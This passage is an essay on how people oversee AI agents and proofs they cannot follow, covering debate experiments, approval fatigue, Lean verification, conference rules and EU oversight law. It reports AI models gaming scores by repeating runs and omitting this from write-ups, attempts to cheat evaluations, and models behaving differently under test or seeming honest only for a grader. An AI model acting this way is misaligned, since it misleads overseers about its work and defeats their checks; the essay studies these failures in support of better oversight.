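If approval is only as good as the overseer's judgement, another AI system might be able to improve that judgement. The simplest kind of help is a critic, a model that looks for mistakes in another model's work. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* cites research which found that general language models asked to criticize each step did better than specially trained step checkers on hard mathematics.

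A judge who can't follow the work may not be able to tell a good criticism of it from a bad one. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and exposing the other's mistakes helps each one win. The judge still has to decide between the answers, but has help finding the weak points.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories, which the models could read but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. In the comparison condition, the judge could question a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases.

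| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate brought the human judges close to the 89 percent that people who could read the stories had scored on a similar set of questions in earlier research. AI judges with access to the stories scored 92.5 percent, and debate closed only about three-fifths of the gap between them and AI judges without access.

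A more persuasive adviser made the AI judges less accurate. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who always agreed with it would be right only half the time. In debates, more persuasive models made the AI judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

Debaters that revised an argument after a critic's feedback were less persuasive than debaters that wrote several arguments and used the best one. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that writing useful criticism is harder than recognizing a good argument.

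These judges lacked only information, since anyone who had read the story could have understood the answer, and a tool confirmed whether each quotation really came from it. A judge without the right training could read every page of a chip design and still not follow an argument about it. Checking the quotations would not help much, because the debaters could quote the design accurately and still disagree about what it meant. The experiment also always included a right answer among the two being debated. If both models make the same mistake about a chip, the judge may never hear the argument against it.

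## People overseeing AI agents whose work they cannot follow

An AI agent can work on a task for hours, opening files, running programs and searching the web, while software records everything it does. The person in charge then has a far more complete record of the agent's conduct than any department store manager had of a clerk's day, but may have no knowledge of which actions lead to good results.

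Suppose an accountant asks an agent to build an invoicing system and then reads the log. One of its 4,000 lines shows that the agent switched off a database setting that stops two people from saving the same invoice at once. A programmer might realize from this line that customers will soon get duplicate bills, but the accountant can learn nothing from it. Similarly, in Kirsch's 1996 survey of software sponsors, monitoring was associated with more control over how the work was done only when the sponsors also knew how to do such work.

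Overseers can often also read the reasoning a model writes out as it decides what to do next, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this text is becoming a less complete record of the model's reasoning.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI into auditing a model before release, monitoring it while it works, and investigating incidents afterwards. Specialists can do the audits and investigations, but much of the monitoring is left to whoever is using the agent.

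### What people check while an agent works

The best evidence on what users check comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic draws on millions of interactions with its models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned these requests off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40 percent.

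Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between stops), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were still supervising, but by watching for moments when they needed to step in rather than approving every step. This is plausible, but people who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

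Users' reasons for interrupting an agent suggest that only some of this watching requires technical knowledge. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which requires knowing something about software. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user doesn't need technical knowledge to notice that an agent has been running for ten minutes.

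Someone with 750 Claude Code sessions may still be unable to program. A person who can't read code might approve everything automatically from the first day because they don't understand the requests, while a professional might do so because they plan to read the finished code. The study doesn't separate these two groups, so it can't show whether ignorance changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar that found experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. This resembles Liu and Wang's finding that experienced liaisons used less behavior control.

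Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they did not. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. Not knowing how the work is done could have the same effect, since someone who can't judge the steps of writing a compiler gains little by approving them.

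### Approval without attention

People who keep approving each action may not check much either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests.

That figure is weak evidence of how carefully users read requests. If one proposed action in 100 is harmful, a user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99 percent, while a user who reads nothing will approve 100 percent. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to mix harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many each user refused.

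Anthropic's alternative is an automatic mode that blocks some actions without asking the user. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases.

Users can also ignore the steps and check what the agent has made. The accountant can create a test invoice and see whether the total is right. Anthropic notes that software is unusually well suited to this because people can test it and compare versions before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort, and sometimes the same expertise as doing the work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' actions in the study. This is consistent with Ouchi's table, although the people who build agents are also programmers and may have started with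 their own work.

Even in software, a score may not mean much until someone has checked how the agent got it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### Proofs that nobody has followed

Mathematics has a better way to check output than most work does. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows by fixed rules from what came before. Someone first has to write the proof in Lean's formal language, which AI systems now do well. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

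Lean checks every step of a proof, so the person relying on it only needs to know whether Lean accepts the proof. For this person the check works as output control, because it makes no difference how the AI found the proof or how many bad ideas it tried first. People can also pass the result on without losing information, as they can with a sales total, and anyone who doubts it can run the check again.

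In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model averaged three hours per result. If a mathematician needed 20 hours to check each paper, checking all 722 would take more than seven years of full-time work.

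Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, explains how far Lean code can replace that reading. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three had any. Lean's users would expect this, but it is weak evidence on its own, since three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

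### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what people had in mind. The blog's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers and can be written like this:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

This statement is false, although it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as properly written, but it will not accept a proof of it.

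A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous. Suppose someone writes the theorem with the extra condition that a is less than zero. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement has no counterexamples and is true for a reason unrelated to Fermat's theorem. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, and a manager who saw only the verdict would think an AI had proved the famous theorem.

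A mathematician who knows Lean would spot either mistake quickly. Mistakes are much harder to spot when the statement depends on long definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library just to state the conjecture. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in the definitions could easily have made it false.

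Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI's model set out to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" can easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

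Six papers that OpenAI posted in December 2026 show the same difference in scope. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is, roughly, that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as the ordinary sphere for the purposes of calculus. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted the proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers make further claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist.

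### The written proof may be a different proof

People who want to learn why a theorem is true will read the written proof, which Lean has not checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how the two can come apart. They took the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the true claim that it is never negative when x is at least −1. They then wrote a false proof, which used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, whereas p(0) is 1. When a user asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the written argument was sound.

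Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One written lemma bounds a function by using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof needs the same review as any other.

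The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority", though Friedman does believe such results. Lean is easier to test than a human expert, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the proof again. (For Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this took 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to the Xena post.) But people must still decide for themselves which statement Lean should check.

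That decision becomes more important as people build on code that few have read. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. They are especially worried by calls to do it as fast as possible.

### Authors who must explain their own papers

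STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the work. For every paper, an author must record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties.

Authors may use AI to do the research and prepare the slides, but one of them has to appear on screen and give the talk. If they don't upload a video, the organizers treat the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch it, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

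Besides correct mathematics, the organizers want a meeting where people learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use there. The video tests whether the authors understand their work, which neither Lean nor a list of theorems can show. Requiring it would be an odd way to check the mathematics, since a theorem can be correct even if its author can't explain it.

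The test is limited because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't ask a recording follow-up questions. Watching the videos also takes time. Authors submitted 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one of them watched each video. That is still probably much less work than finding out from the papers alone which authors understand their own papers.

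### Research without a proof checker

Most research has nothing like Lean. A new way to train an AI model may raise a test score, but the score can't show whether the idea is new or whether the experiment answers the question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore chose graders who already knew the work well. They took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade what it produced.

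Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and more money for experiments. The agents did all of the engineering, debugged computers, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. An overseer who could judge only whether the work was finished might have been impressed.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the data and experiments poorly justified and the conclusions broader than the evidence supported. In one case, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The authors did find some minor results interesting.

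Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to help explain what had gone wrong. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The researchers knew how such research normally goes, so they could see that the agent had committed too early. Someone without that knowledge might have thought it was being efficient.

The AI reviewers were less helpful than they first appeared. One, a copy of the model that could see only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and its final criticisms largely matched the human experts'. But both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether this reviewer recognized poor work or would have rejected any paper. A different AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

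The graders knew that an AI had written the two papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, though nearly all the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample was small partly because each paper took experts days to grade. Ordinary peer review takes less of experts' time but is less reliable. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

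### A score to beat

Research groups can also give agents a number to improve, which makes the result easier to judge, but agents can game the number. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after allowing for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 found no real improvement.

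Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Suppose a useless change leaves the average score at 50 and luck makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5 on average. This gain is luck and would disappear if someone ran the method again.

One write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and the other left them out. The researchers found them in the transcripts, where both models had noted that repeating runs would inflate their scores. The write-ups also gave little credit to the existing methods behind the models' ideas. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which would remove much of the benefit of delegating it.

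Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating when they reviewed their agents' code and the raw record of the models' output. Their agents tended to drop attractive claims when experiments failed. The comparison is loose because the AI models were different, but the difference in behavior is roughly what the several-task model of pay would lead us to expect. A worker with a single score to raise has more reason to manipulate that score than one whose paper an expert will read.

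### What boards and regulators can ask for

A manager who uses agents usually has to answer to someone else. A bank's board, for example, may want evidence that the bank supervises its lending agent properly, and its members may know less about the agent than the manager does. The manager can easily give them a percentage. Anthropic's study includes several percentages of this kind, such as its estimate that 73 percent of agents' actions appeared to have a person involved in some way.

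A board can compare such figures between departments and from quarter to quarter, but they don't show whether the person understood what the agent was doing. Like the records that Power's auditors checked, a click of approval proves only that someone followed the procedure. If the board rewards a high approval count, the manager can raise it by adding more approval requests, which may make users pay less attention to each.

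Scores on capability tests have a similar weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Owen and Bye also work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capabilities index. A board could easily have seen that ranking without hearing from the people who knew the work.

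European law asks for more than a score. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those for sorting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for signs of malfunction or unexpected performance
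- stay aware that they may rely on it too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

A person can understand a system's limitations without knowing how to do its work. A loan officer may know that a system does badly with self-employed applicants and still be unable to tell whether it has assessed a particular baker's application correctly. To interpret and override the output well, the officer also needs to know something about lending. A regulator would find that knowledge hard to check from outside, and may have to rely on training certificates and written procedures.

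Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits if there is no such rule. But its argument is consistent with the evidence on approval fatigue, and it proposes a stricter test, which is whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. If so, a regulator who accepts good results in place of an inspectable record gives up information that may be needed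 when a result is bad.

### How agents differ from employees

The research on shops and software teams assumes that supervisors oversee people. Like an employee, an AI agent may know more than its supervisor and may pursue something other than what the supervisor wants. But a supervisor can do things with an agent that no employer can do with a person.

A supervisor can run the same agent many times on cases with known answers. The hospital manager in the earlier example was only 71 percent confident that a surgeon was careful after ten survivors in a row. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to have an error rate of 8 or 16 percent, like those surgeons, and that the supervisor can give it 100 realistic test cases in an afternoon. If it fails eight of them, the probability that it is the careful kind is

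0.08⁸ × 0.92⁹² / (0.08⁸ × 0.92⁹² + 0.16⁸ × 0.84⁹²) = 94 percent

Judging by results is therefore faster with agents, at least where someone has test cases with reliable answers. It works less well if the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A score also means little if the agent can find the answers, as METR's difficulty with cheating shows.

Developers can also change a copy of an AI agent and see how its behavior changes, as in the study of reward-seeking. An employer can't make two copies of a job applicant, teach them different things about the boss, and compare how honest they are.

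But copies share their faults, so 100 copies of an agent may all agree on the same mistake. Errors can also spread further than one person's would. If a hospital uses copies of one agent on every ward, any fault in the agent will be present on all of them, whereas a careless surgeon harms only their own patients.

Agents also have no careers to lose. The chief executives of English hospital trusts could lose their jobs over a bad star rating, and presumably worked harder to avoid one. A supervisor can stop using an agent, but can't withhold a salary or damage its job prospects. Developers can reward good results during training, but the person who later uses the agent usually can't.

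In the economic models, judging an AI agent by its results has an advantage, because the agent needs no compensation for risk. Having no career would also remove the wish to look clever that misled Prat's fund managers. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent's reports will be honest, as the inflated research results show. Training may have taught AI models to produce reports that people rate highly, which could have much the same effect as ambition.

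Organizations can still hold a person responsible for an AI's work. STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. This gives authors a reason to check an AI's work, but not the knowledge to do so. An author who can't follow the proof risks their reputation by relying on someone else's judgement or on the proof checker Lean.

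### Shared values that are hard to verify

Supervisors who can judge neither how work is done nor its results can rely on clan control, which works through shared values, as hospitals do with doctors. AI developers try something similar when they train models to be honest, respect people's wishes or admit uncertainty. An agent whose goals matched its supervisor's would need much less checking.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is unclear. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps a supervisor who can't follow the work, because the agent brings them some of the difficult decisions. In about 35 percent of these stops, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. But the study doesn't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments,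 and someone who can't follow the work may not be able to choose.

The main objection is that values are hard to verify. The study of reward-seeking showed how a model can look honest only because it believes its grader rewards honesty. The AI Security Institute says that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and cites recent incidents in which they did not, including one during its own testing.

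Nobody can inspect a doctor's values directly either, but hospitals have long experience of how medical training affects people, and colleagues work alongside new doctors for years. A doctor who lies to a patient has usually had earlier chances to lie about smaller things. Clan control also depends on slow learning and stable membership, but a company may replace the model behind its agents several times a year, and what people learned about the old model's character may not apply to the new one.

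A hospital also spreads its risk over many people. If one doctor in 100 has bad values, a hospital with 100 doctors will have one such doctor on average, and the other 99 may notice. If a model has a one in 100 chance of having bad values, a hospital that uses 100 copies of it has a one in 100 chance that every copy is bad, and otherwise none are. If they are all bad, the hospital can't rely on the copies to report one another, so it would need a different model, or people who know the work, to check them.
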